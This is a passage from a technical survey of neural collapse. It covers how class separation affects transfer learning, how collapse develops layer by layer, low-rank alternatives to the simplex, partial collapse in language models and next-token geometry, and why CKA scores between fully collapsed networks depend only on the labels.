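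The more collapsed versions had also trained for longer on the coarse task, so other effects of long training could explain part of the difference. The MNIST result is noisy because it comes from only 100 test images.

### Losses that separate classes more strongly

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared networks that had all finished training. They trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. They measured class separation as

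R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

with distance defined as one minus the cosine. R² is 1 when every class has collapsed to a point. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last-layer features for each of eight other datasets. Four of the losses show the pattern:

| Loss | R² | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on types of food | Accuracy on models of car |
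|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 |
| Cosine softmax (normalised features and weights) | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Plain cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses but gave the best features for most of the other tasks. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

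Different losses may differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature within one loss, cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 per cent but increased class separation (R²) from 0.562 to 0.770. Accuracy at classifying car models fell from 45.1 to 25.7 per cent. Because the two networks were equally accurate on ImageNet, this is stronger evidence that separation itself reduces accuracy on new tasks.

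Strong separation did help when the new task used the training classes. Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the linear layer for ImageNet, using 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on, and features with more separation gave better results. Slightly more separation helped on only one transfer dataset, a set of cat and dog breeds, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe features with more separation as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

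Training the whole network on the new task made the choice of loss matter much less, with average accuracy ranging only from 85.1 to 86.4 per cent across losses. Hui and colleagues also retrained whole networks and found that collapse hurt performance, but their new tasks divided the original classes, and collapse should do the most harm on tasks of that kind.

### Controlling how far features collapse

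Collapse can help detect images that belong to none of the training classes. If familiar images lie close to the corners of a simplex, an unfamiliar image that lands between them is easier to spot. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed layers were better for detecting unfamiliar images but worse for classifying images from new classes.

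They therefore built networks with both kinds of layer. The main part, the encoder, has an extra loss term that pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour, which resists collapse. After it comes a projector, two layers with weights fixed in the form of a simplex, which encourages collapse. For VGG17, averaged over eight other datasets, the results were:

| Features | NC1 (lower means more collapsed) | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted as familiar |
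|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| New network, encoder | 2.175 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| New network, projector | 0.393 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The last column uses a threshold at which the network accepts 95 per cent of familiar images. Even the best figure is poor, because the network accepts about two thirds of unfamiliar images.

Much of the improvement on new classes may also come from a change in normalisation. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the current batch, with a method that treats each image separately. When they kept batch normalisation in the new network, its error on new classes was 52.0 per cent, no better than the ordinary network's. Batch normalisation also made the encoder more collapsed, so this comparison can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of normalisation. In a small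 vision transformer, the full method barely changed the error on new classes.

By contrast, Koromilas and colleagues tested replacements for the cross-entropy loss that bring networks closer to collapse, and the best of them averaged 70.7 per cent on eight transfer tasks, against 67.0 for cross-entropy. But the method with a fixed simplex classifier averaged only 54.6, although it also came much closer to a simplex than cross-entropy did on CIFAR100. They measured collapse on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which were also among the transfer tasks, so the transfer scores must come from networks trained on other data.

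Researchers therefore have not settled whether more collapse always harms transfer to classes outside the training set. They agree more about tasks that divide the training classes into subclasses, which Koromilas and colleagues themselves list as a possible weakness of collapsed features.

### Collapse in some directions only

Part of the disagreement may arise because the usual measures add up variation in all directions. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, consider only the direction from one class mean to another. If d is the distance between the two means and σ² is the variance of a class along the line between them, their measure is

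Ṽ = σ²/d²

A classifier that picks the nearest mean makes a mistake only when a feature vector lies more than d/2 from its own mean towards the other one. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how often a variable strays far from its mean, the probability of this is at most

4Ṽ / (1 + 4Ṽ)

Once the two class means are known, variation at right angles to the line between them does not affect the decision. When a classifier has only a few examples, this variation does matter, because it makes the estimated means less accurate.

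Luthra and colleagues tested this on self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, often by learning to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph. They trained four kinds on Mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs and used the class labels only for measurement. Ṽ fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.12, while the total variation within classes, relative to the distance between classes, decreased only modestly. At Ṽ = 0.03, the formula's upper bound on the error is about 11 per cent for two classes with known means.

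The remaining variation lets one set of features serve several tasks. Suppose a network represents both the colour and the shape of objects, and the two are independent. If the direction that separates red from blue also partly separated squares from circles, red squares and red circles would lie at different positions along it, which would increase the variation within "red" in the direction where it has to be small. Luthra and colleagues prove that small Ṽ for two independent, balanced sets of classes forces their separating directions to be nearly perpendicular. In a ResNet18 trained without labels on artificial images, the directions for colour, background, shape and size became nearly perpendicular.

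A classifier that fully collapsed its inputs by colour would give red squares and red circles the same features, losing the difference in shape. The self-supervised networks kept distinctions of both colour and shape, and one-hot labels can't be the reason, because the networks were trained without them. People still influenced the result by selecting the images and, for most of these methods, deciding which alterations to an image the network should learn to ignore.

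## How far back into the network collapse reaches

The labels can explain agreement between two networks only in the layers that the labels have shaped. In the last layer of a collapsed classifier, an image's features depend almost entirely on its label, while the first layer is only one step from the pixels. Several groups have measured how the features change between these two layers.

### Collapse layer by layer

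Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, measured all four properties at every layer of perceptrons, convolutional networks and ResNets trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN. For NC1, they computed the share of a layer's total variance that lies within classes:

share within classes = tr Σ_W / (tr Σ_W + tr Σ_B)

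From some depth onward, the variance between classes exceeded the variance within them, and the within-class share of the variance stayed small in every later layer. Rangamani and colleagues count a layer as collapsed if this share is below about 0.2, which is a much weaker condition than the original NC1.

In the collapsed layers, picking the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the whole network. The class means also lay mostly in the directions that the layer's weight matrix amplifies most. They came close to forming a simplex in the deepest layers, but their lengths and angles still varied in the earlier collapsed layers, especially in convolutional networks.

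In 10-layer perceptrons trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, layers 7 to 10 collapsed. When Rangamani and colleagues fixed these four layers as simplex matrices and trained only the first six, accuracy did not fall. It did fall when they also fixed earlier layers. But a simplex matrix as large as a hidden layer is almost an identity matrix, so it does little more than subtract the units' average from each unit. The experiment therefore mainly shows that six trained layers are enough for these tasks.

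### A constant rate of separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a simple formula for the progress from layer to layer. Let D_l be the trace of Σ_W Σ_B† after l layers, which is C times the NC1 measure of Papyan and colleagues. In trained networks,

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, so every layer removes about the same fraction of D. In a 20-layer perceptron trained on FashionMNIST, ρ was 0.818, which means that D halved about every 3.45 layers. Across nine perceptrons with 4, 8 or 20 layers, the correlation between the logarithm of D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1. The law also held in convolutional networks, and in ResNets when He and Su measured D after each block, though slightly less cleanly.

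If D shrinks by the same factor ρ at every layer, collapse has no sharp starting point, and the number of layers that count as collapsed depends on the threshold chosen for D. With ρ = 0.818, a threshold ten times stricter would move the starting point by more than 11 layers.

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker et al., 2023) reports that almost all of the reduction in within-class variance happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing with depth. The early drop in variance is compatible with a constant rate, because if each layer removes the same fraction of what remains, the early layers remove most of the total. At ρ = 0.818, the first ten layers remove 87 per cent of D, and the next nine reduce it to about 2 per cent of its original value.

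The law emerges only during training. In a network with random weights, D can increase from layer to layer. At first the lower layers improve fastest, and the upper layers catch up later. In one run of 600 epochs, the law began to appear at epoch 100. He and Su found that it emerges before neural collapse.

To study the order in which layers collapse, Hui and colleagues trained a perceptron with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. This is consistent with the faster early progress of the lower layers, because the last layer's features reflect the combined effect of all the layers. Hui and colleagues call the result preliminary, and they could not tell whether the earlier layers would collapse fully or level off.

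### A model with several free layers

The unconstrained features model covers only the last layer. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, extended it to L layers of weights. The optimiser chooses a free matrix of features H₁ and the weight matrices W₁ to W_L to minimise

(1/2N) ‖W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ( … W₂ σ(W₁H₁))) − Y‖² + penalties on H₁, W₁, …, W_L

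Here N is the number of training examples, σ is the ReLU function and Y contains the one-hot labels. The layers have no biases, so the class means in a collapsed solution are perpendicular before centring.

For two classes, Súkeník and colleagues proved that the optimum is collapsed at any depth, unless the penalties are so strong that all the weights and features are zero. Earlier proofs covered either two layers with more than two classes, under an extra assumption, or several layers without ReLU.

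They also tested whether a real network could produce the features that the model treats as free variables. They trained a small version of the model until it collapsed, froze its weight matrices and attached them to a ResNet20 with random weights. The collapse disappeared at first but returned as the ResNet20 learned to classify CIFAR10 images through the frozen layers.

### Solutions with fewer dimensions

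With more classes and layers, collapse loses to solutions that span fewer dimensions. To see why weight decay favours them, suppose that a product of L matrices has to multiply a vector in one direction by s. The smallest penalty comes from multiplying by s^(1/L) in each matrix, which gives a sum of squares of L × s^(2/L). The table compares ten directions of strength 1 with five directions of strength 2:

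| Matrices | Penalty per matrix, ten directions of strength 1 | Penalty per matrix, five directions of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.7 |

As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for any positive s, so the penalty comes to depend only on the number of directions used. A collapsed solution of the deep model uses C directions in every layer.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, constructed a solution that uses far fewer directions. With ten classes, each class is assigned one of the ten possible pairs of the numbers 1 to 5. The hidden layers then need only five directions, one for each number. The features of the class with the pair {1, 2}, for example, have equal components along directions 1 and 2.

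The last ReLU then recovers the missing dimensions. Each unit before it subtracts two of the five directions and adds the other three, so its output is positive only for pairs that contain neither of the subtracted numbers. There are ten ways to choose the two numbers, and the ten units give the classifier ten independent directions again.

The last-layer features of this solution do not form a simplex. Each pair shares a number with six others and none with the remaining three. After centring, a class mean has a cosine of 0.05 with the means of the six classes whose pairs share a number with its own, and −0.43 with the means of the other three. In a simplex, all nine cosines would be −0.11.

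Súkeník and colleagues prove that this kind of solution has a lower loss than collapse when there are three layers and at least ten classes, or at least four layers and at least six classes. The number of directions grows only as the square root of the number of classes. Within-class collapse remains optimal in the last layer, because giving all examples of a class the same features requires no extra dimensions.

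Gradient descent finds solutions like this in real networks. Súkeník and colleagues added five fully connected layers to a ResNet20 and trained the whole network with strong weight decay. In the third added layer, instead of 10 dimensions, the class means spanned 8 or 9 on CIFAR10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. The features of each class still collapsed in all the added layers. Training produced the pair construction itself in one MNIST network.

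In the model, the loss is the same no matter which class gets which position, as it is with the square arrangement of four classes in a plane.

### Why collapse still occurs

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) found the same bias toward fewer dimensions with cross-entropy loss, in a model whose layers have no ReLU. In this model, no collapsed solution is a global minimum when there are three or more layers and at least four classes, or two layers and at least six classes.

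The alternative to neural collapse groups the classes into pairs. If cats are paired with dogs, a cat picture gets a positive score for "cat", an equally negative score for "dog" and zero for everything else. With C classes, this takes C/2 dimensions instead of the C−1 that neural collapse takes. Cross-entropy allows it because the correct class only has to have the highest score. Arranging the classes around a circle would achieve that in two dimensions.

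Garrod and Keating give two reasons why training often ends in collapse anyway. When the penalties are weak, the loss does not curve downwards in any direction around some collapsed solutions, so gradient descent can settle there. The set of collapsed solutions also gains dimensions faster than the alternatives as the layers get wider, which probably makes it easier to find, though this argument is heuristic.

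Súkeník and colleagues also found that wide layers and weak weight decay made training in their model more likely to end in collapse, even though other solutions had lower loss. In these cases, the simplex came from the optimiser's path as well as from the labels and the loss.

These results concern plain stacks of layers, in which every weight matrix has to carry all the directions forward. In a residual network, the shortcuts carry them forward without any weights, which is probably why the simplex can still be optimal in very deep ResNets and transformers.

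### A mechanism that uses the images

Models with free features cannot explain how one layer builds on the features of another. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, propose a mechanism that starts from the data. For a predictor f and an input x, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the class scores, with one row per input coordinate and one column per class. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

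M = average over training inputs of J(x) J(x)ᵀ

M gives a large weight to directions in which a small change in the input affects the scores a lot, and no weight to directions that do not affect the scores. Multiplying the inputs by M therefore stretches them along the heavily weighted directions and removes their components along the directions with no weight.

A linear predictor shows how this can produce collapse. If f(x) = βᵀx equals the one-hot label y for every training image, then J(x) = β and M = ββᵀ, so Mx = β(βᵀx) = βy. Multiplying by M therefore sends all training images with the same label to the same point.

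Beaglehole and colleagues tested the idea in a network that does not learn by backpropagation. Each layer fits a kernel regression to the labels, computes M from it, multiplies the features by the square root of M and applies a random non-linear map. On CIFAR10 and MNIST, the features had almost fully collapsed after 18 layers, with the class means close to a simplex. The multiplication produced all of the reduction in within-class variation, while the random map slightly increased the variation.

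They also prove that the distance from full collapse shrinks by a constant factor with each layer, up to a small error, much as in He and Su's law. The proof assumes that the data have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and that the kernel regression is close to linear.

In ordinary networks, the matrix WᵀW shows which input directions a layer amplifies. Beaglehole and colleagues compared it with the AGOP at the same layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.74 for both a ResNet on CIFAR10 and a perceptron on MNIST, where unrelated directions would give about 0.04 at most. This amplification, rather than the ReLU, also produced most of the reduction in within-class variation. This evidence is suggestive but correlational, and it comes from networks that started with small weights. In those networks, the class means strongly approached a simplex only in the last layer.

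In this account, the images determine which directions a predictor can use and how quickly the features collapse, but the labels still determine the final arrangement. In the linear example, any labels the predictor can fit produce collapse, including random ones.

### The variation that remains

Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, studied the variation left inside each class. They trained perceptrons with six hidden layers on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. The NC1 measure of this variation fell with depth, and it fell at every layer with further training.

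For each class, they computed a connectivity pattern, which is the set of correlations between all pairs of units across the images of that class. They then split each class into random halves and compared the patterns of the two halves. In the last hidden layer, the difference between halves rose to between 14 and 242 times its initial value. The patterns of different classes also moved apart, but very unevenly, with the standard deviation of the distances between them at 79 to 115 per cent of the average.

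This does not contradict NC1, because correlations do not depend on how large the variation is. So far, the uneven distances mostly reflect silent units, and there is little reason to read them as evidence that the network still represents some classes as more alike than others. In the last hidden layer, 24 to 56 per cent of the units were silent for every image of a typical class, and most of these units responded to other classes. The distances between the connectivity patterns closely followed the differences in the number of silent units, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. When Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto removed the units that were silent for many classes, the effects weakened but did not disappear.

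### What determines the number of collapsed layers

Collapse typically affects several layers before the output, such as four out of ten in the perceptrons of Rangamani and colleagues. The number varies, partly with how many layers the task requires. Parker and colleagues found that shallow layers are enough to learn simple datasets, while difficult ones require the whole network. He and Su got the best separation with 6 layers on MNIST, 10 on FashionMNIST and 12 on CIFAR10. In a network much deeper than its task requires, the extra layers receive features that are already close to collapse. But extra depth does not always improve the final separation. On FashionMNIST, 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than 8-layer ones.

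Weight decay also affects how far back collapse reaches, and the clearest evidence comes from regression. Rangamani and Unal found collapse in several layers below the output of 8-layer perceptrons and ResNets. The features in these layers varied almost entirely along as many directions as there were targets, and a linear map from them predicted the targets about as well as the whole network did. It is still unknown whether this is the optimum of a deep model with free features.

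They then varied the weight decay of a ResNet18 that predicted a simulated car's speed and steering angle. The later layers collapsed at a weight decay of 0.005 but not at 0.0005 or less, where the network still had low error on both training and test images. On an artificial task, too much weight decay produced collapsed layers but worse predictions.

Stronger weight decay pushes a classifier's class means into fewer dimensions, so it does not simply extend the simplex to earlier layers. With weak weight decay, a network can perform well while its later layers still hold image information that is not needed to predict the targets.

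## Language models and next-word targets

A language model is a classifier whose labels come from its training text, whereas people assign the labels for an image classifier. Given the text so far, called the context, the model scores every word in its vocabulary as the possible next word. (The vocabulary consists of tokens, which can be pieces of words or punctuation marks, but this section calls them words.) The loss is the usual cross-entropy, and the correct class is the word that comes next in the text.

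### Why the simplex is out of reach

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions that normally go with neural collapse. Language models meet none of them.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has one of about 128,000. Both vocabularies are far larger than the number of feature dimensions, so the class means cannot all be equally far apart. The classes also vary widely in size. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that Wu and Papyan used, a word occurs 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Most language models train for a few epochs at most, so training stops long before the loss could approach zero.

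The last condition, that similar inputs have the same label, fails in next-word prediction. Over half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of these. The network computes the same feature vector for this context every time, so the vector belongs to the class "comma" and to at least one other class. Two classes that share a vector cannot shrink to two separate points, no matter how many dimensions the network has or how long it trains. The average loss on this context can't reach zero either, and would be at least 0.56 even if a single other word made up the remaining quarter.

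### Partial collapse in small models

Wu and Papyan measured how close language models come to collapse. They trained transformers on stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written using about 1,500 words that a child might know. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens. The transformers came in 30 sizes, with 1 to 12 layers and 64 to 1,024 feature dimensions, and were trained for 1, 3 or 10 epochs with weak or strong weight decay. The largest had 205 million parameters, which is small for a language model.

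The four properties needed new measures. For NC1, Wu and Papyan averaged this quantity over all pairs of classes c and k, where σ_c² is the variance of the features in class c:

(σ_c² + σ_k²) / (2 ‖μ_c − μ_k‖⁴)

Galanti and colleagues' measure V has the same form but uses the square of the distance instead of the fourth power. Since a simplex was impossible, Wu and Papyan also tested a weaker form of NC2, in which the directions of the class means are spread evenly over a sphere. For NC3, they measured the cosine between each class's mean and its row of W. They also tested a weaker form, in which that cosine is the same for all classes.

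The last column of the table comes from a separate test, described below.

| Property | Change with size and training | R² with validation loss, 21 models of one size |
|---|---|---|
| NC1: little variation within classes | Much stronger, especially with width | 0.19 |
| NC2: equal lengths | Stronger | 0.03 |
| NC2: equal angles | Weaker with size | 0.22 |
| Weaker NC2: even spread over a sphere | Steadily stronger | 0.49 |
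| NC3: rows of W aligned with class means | No consistent change | 0.32 |
| Weaker NC3: same alignment for all classes | Stronger with width and training | 0.00 |
| NC4: nearest-mean decisions | Mostly stronger | 0.49 |

The average cosine between class means fell towards zero in larger models, but centring alone nearly guarantees this with so many classes. The relative spread of the cosines is more informative, and it grew with model size.

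Across about 230 models, those with less variation within classes, more evenly spread means and more nearest-mean decisions had lower validation loss. This is weak evidence that collapse helps, because larger and longer-trained models would have a lower loss anyway. Wu and Papyan therefore trained 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Five of the seven measures were still significantly related to validation loss. But the p-values for NC1 and equal angles were 0.049 and 0.032, which would not be significant after correcting for testing seven measures. The p-values for the even spread of the means and the nearest-mean decisions were much lower, at 0.0002 and 0.0001.

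### Larger models

Later measurements on larger models cast doubt on the trend in NC1. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that a measure that divides by the fourth power of the distance depends on the scale of the features. If every vector doubles in length, the geometry stays the same but the measure falls to a quarter. Abrahao had used such a measure in an earlier version of the work and found that variation within classes improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest model in a family. A factor of 64 of this came from the larger number of feature dimensions alone. When the distance was squared instead, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan's class means also grew longer with width and training, so part of the collapse they found may have the same cause.

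Abrahao instead divided the total variance of the features into three shares, which do not depend on the scale of the features. The features came from the second-to-last layer of 14 pretrained models in the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao used a clustering method to sort the words into ten groups by their class means.

| Source of variance | Share in 13 of the 14 models |
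|---|---|
| Different contexts followed by the same word | 79–91% |
| Different words in the same group | 4–13% |
| Different groups of words | 4–12% |

The exception, GPT-2 XL, still had 69 per cent in the first row, which would be close to zero in a collapsed classifier. In these models, the variance within classes is roughly four to eleven times the variance between them, and it does not shrink consistently as models get larger.

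Abrahao also proves that some variation has to remain. Take two words such as "he" and "she", and consider only the contexts in which one of them comes next. Let q be the probability the model gives to "he" rather than "she". It depends on u · h, where u is the difference between the two words' rows in W. If h were the same in all these contexts, q would be too, and the model could not use the context to choose. The exact statement is

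average squared distance of h from its mean ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

where q̄ is the average of q, I is the information that the context gives the model about which of the two words to choose, and R is an upper limit on the length of u.

The bound is loose, since the variation along u was typically 21 times the minimum in the 286 word pairs that Abrahao measured. The bound also explains little about the largest share in the table. The means of different words in a group were more spread out where the choice among them depended more on context, as the argument suggests, but the variation among contexts followed by the same word showed no such relationship. Abrahao thinks this variation stores information about the context that the model needs for the rest of its prediction. That is plausible, since a context contains much more than information about one pair of words, but the bound doesn't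 establish it.

### A theory for distributions over words

If a context occurs many times, the average of its one-hot targets is a probability distribution over next words. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) use these distributions as the targets in an unconstrained features model, which has one free vector h_j for each distinct context j and one row w_z for each word z. The theory describes the solution in the limit where the penalties go to zero, and it assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words.

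The solution depends mainly on a table S with one row per word and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. Let S̃ be S with each column's average subtracted from its entries.

As the penalties vanish, the matrix of scores WH splits into two parts. One part stays finite and sets the odds between the words that do follow a context:

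(w_z − w_z′) · h_j = log (p_jz / p_jz′)

where p_jz is the share of the occurrences of context j in which word z comes next. The other part separates these words from the words that never follow the context. No finite score gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so this part keeps growing, and eventually it determines the directions of all the vectors. It depends only on S, so it ignores how often each word follows.

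The growing part is exactly proportional to S̃ in symmetric cases, and was similar to it in the other cases Zhao and colleagues examined. The singular value decomposition of S̃ then determines the angles and relative lengths, just as that of the label matrix determines them in the SELI geometry for unequal classes. Training on next words therefore amounts to factorising the table of which words follow which contexts. Contexts with the same set of next words end up pointing in the same direction, and contexts with overlapping sets tend to lie close together. If each context has one next word and all words are equally common, the result is the simplex again.

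### Four contexts and three words

Suppose a tiny corpus has only three possible next words, with these continuations:

| Context | bread | soup | car | Column of S̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ate the | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) |
| He cooked the | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) |
| He sliced the | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
| She parked the | 0 | 0 | 1 | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) |

For this corpus, S̃ passes Zhao and colleagues' test for being the exact solution, so its singular value decomposition gives the angles between the optimal feature vectors. For comparison, the last column below shows the angles for a corpus that contains each context only once: "She ate the bread", "He cooked the soup", "He sliced the bread" and "She parked the car".

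| Pair of contexts | Several continuations | One continuation each |
|---|---|---|
| ate, cooked | 0° | 117° |
| ate, sliced | 75° | 0° |
| ate, parked | 180° | 117° |
| sliced, parked | 105° | 117° |

When each context has only one continuation, eating is as far from cooking as from parking. With several continuations per context, eating and cooking coincide, slicing is fairly close to both, and parking points in the opposite direction. The rows of W follow a similar pattern, with "bread" and "soup" about 100 degrees apart and "car" at least 125 degrees from either. These graded distances come from the overlap between continuations, not from graded labels like those that put cats near dogs.

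These angles are the same whether "bread" follows "She ate the" nine times in ten or once in ten. This is the theory's least realistic feature, because a single misprint in the corpus changes S as much as a common phrase does.

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on small transformers that meet the theory's assumptions. One had four layers and 128 feature dimensions, and learned about 400 distinct contexts with a vocabulary of 104 words. When the loss came within about 0.0001 of its minimum, the angles between the model's features closely resembled the prediction. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had nearly the same direction. Practical language models have far fewer dimensions than words and do not train to the lowest possible loss, so the theory describes a limit they don't reach.

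### Broad distinctions first

Each singular vector of S̃ divides the words, and the contexts, into two opposing sets. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, treat these divisions as concepts. They built a dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", completed with the names of plants and animals. The division with the largest singular value separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

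They also show that models learn the divisions in this order during training. With squared error and small starting weights, the time needed to learn a division is inversely proportional to its singular value. In a two-layer transformer, the categories "animals" and "plants" emerged by epoch 20, while narrower ones such as "lives in water" developed between epochs 40 and 200.

In ordinary text, most single divisions had no clear meaning, but combinations of five to seven picked out recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, months and numbers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found similar groups in GPT-2, although they show them as word clouds and don't measure how often such groups occur.

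### Contexts that occur only once

The theory requires contexts that repeat, but long ones almost never do. A context of several hundred words has probably been written only once, so its next-word target is a one-hot vector. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that with such targets, language models should learn a geometry that depends only on the next word, like the last column of the table of angles. Yet the models clearly represent similarities between contexts.

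To see how this could happen, the researchers trained transformers on artificial languages in which every context is unique. In the simplest, an input consists of an identification number, a colour term such as DARK_RED and a shape term such as SMALL_CIRCLE. The label is one of eight combinations, such as RED_CIRCLE. As one-hot vectors, RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE are no more alike than any other two labels. But after 30 epochs, the features of inputs that shared a colour or a shape were closer together. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened and the features had moved towards a simplex. Both the early pattern and the later collapse were clearest in the larger models.

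The similarity must come from the inputs. Red circles and red squares contain the same colour terms, so a training step that moves the features of one also moves those of the other. Zhao and colleagues study a simplified model that adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to length one. They prove that, under some conditions on the starting weights, the first step of gradient descent favours shared attributes, although the global minimum is still the simplex. When Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR10 image class in two, they saw the same order of events, with the two halves starting out together.

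Developers may stop training practical language models while this early structure is still present. These models mostly train on new text instead of repeating a small dataset for thousands of epochs, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results apply to them. Even in new text, short contexts such as the first few words of a document do repeat, with several different continuations.

So far, saved versions of real models show no sign of moving steadily toward a symmetric arrangement during training. In the Pythia models, Abrahao found that the share of variance that lies between groups of words peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand training steps and then fell to about 6 per cent. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, from another family, followed a similar course. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models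 from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found that the number of dimensions the features effectively use first dropped quickly and then grew substantially.

### From text to the world

In the theory for repeated contexts, the loss still determines the geometry and the optimiser still uses only the targets, but the content of the targets is different. A one-hot label for "cat" carries no information about dogs. "She ate the" and "He cooked the" have the same continuations because people eat what they cook, so a table of which words follow which contexts carries some information about food and cars.

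The calendar is a more exact example. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied how often pairs of words appear near each other, which is a simpler statistic than next-word targets. For two months, this frequency depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The strongest components of such a table are a sine and a cosine, so month number i gets the coordinates

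(cos 2πi/12, sin 2πi/12)

and the twelve months form a circle. They do so both in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. By a related argument, a linear probe can recover the year of a historical event or the position of a city from its vector.

The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words become more or less frequent with the time of year, and each month's pattern of association with those words is enough to place it on the circle. The cycle of the seasons thus affects so much of the text that no single set of sentences is needed to convey it.

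But these are statistics of human writing. The circle of months reflects both the physical seasons and the convention of dividing the year into twelve. Cities that people seldom write about contribute little to the table. The classes are words, so the targets contain human concepts from the start, as image labels do. Two language models trained on similar text could agree because of the world or because of the people who described it. The same doubt applies to the convergence that Huh and colleagues conjecture.

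One experiment partly avoids this problem by using sequences that people didn't write. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with sequences of symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The best possible predictor would track the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the language models' internal features, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The language models had learned from human text, but the structure in the prompts came from the artificial processes. A probe shows that the information is present in some directions, but not that it determines the arrangement of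 the features as a whole.

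## What similarity scores report when collapsed networks are compared

Researchers usually judge whether two networks have learned similar representations by using a score that compares how the networks arrange the same inputs. If both networks have fully collapsed, the most common of these scores depends only on the labels, so one can calculate it without running either network.

### Centred kernel alignment

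Let X be a matrix with one row of features per image for one network, and let Y be the same for the other, with each column's average subtracted. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are then tables of the inner products between all pairs of images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare networks by linear CKA:

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / ( √(Σ_ij K_ij²) × √(Σ_ij L_ij²) )

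This score is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. The networks can have different numbers of features because both tables have one row and one column per image.

Rotating all the features or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score, but stretching them in a single direction does. The score is designed this way because one that stayed the same under every invertible linear change could not distinguish between any two representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are images.

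### Two networks with the same labels

Suppose that two networks have fully collapsed on the same training images, with C classes of equal size. In the first network, the centred features of every image equal its class mean, which has some length a. By NC2, the inner product of two images is a² if they share a class and −a²/(C−1) if they don't. So K = a²/(C−1) × S, where

S_ij = C−1 if images i and j have the same label, and −1 otherwise

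The second network has class means of some other length b, so L = b²/(C−1) × S. The constants cancel, and CKA is exactly 1.

This result does not depend on the architecture, the random seed or the content of the images. If the two networks had memorised the same random labels, S would contain those labels and the score would still be 1.

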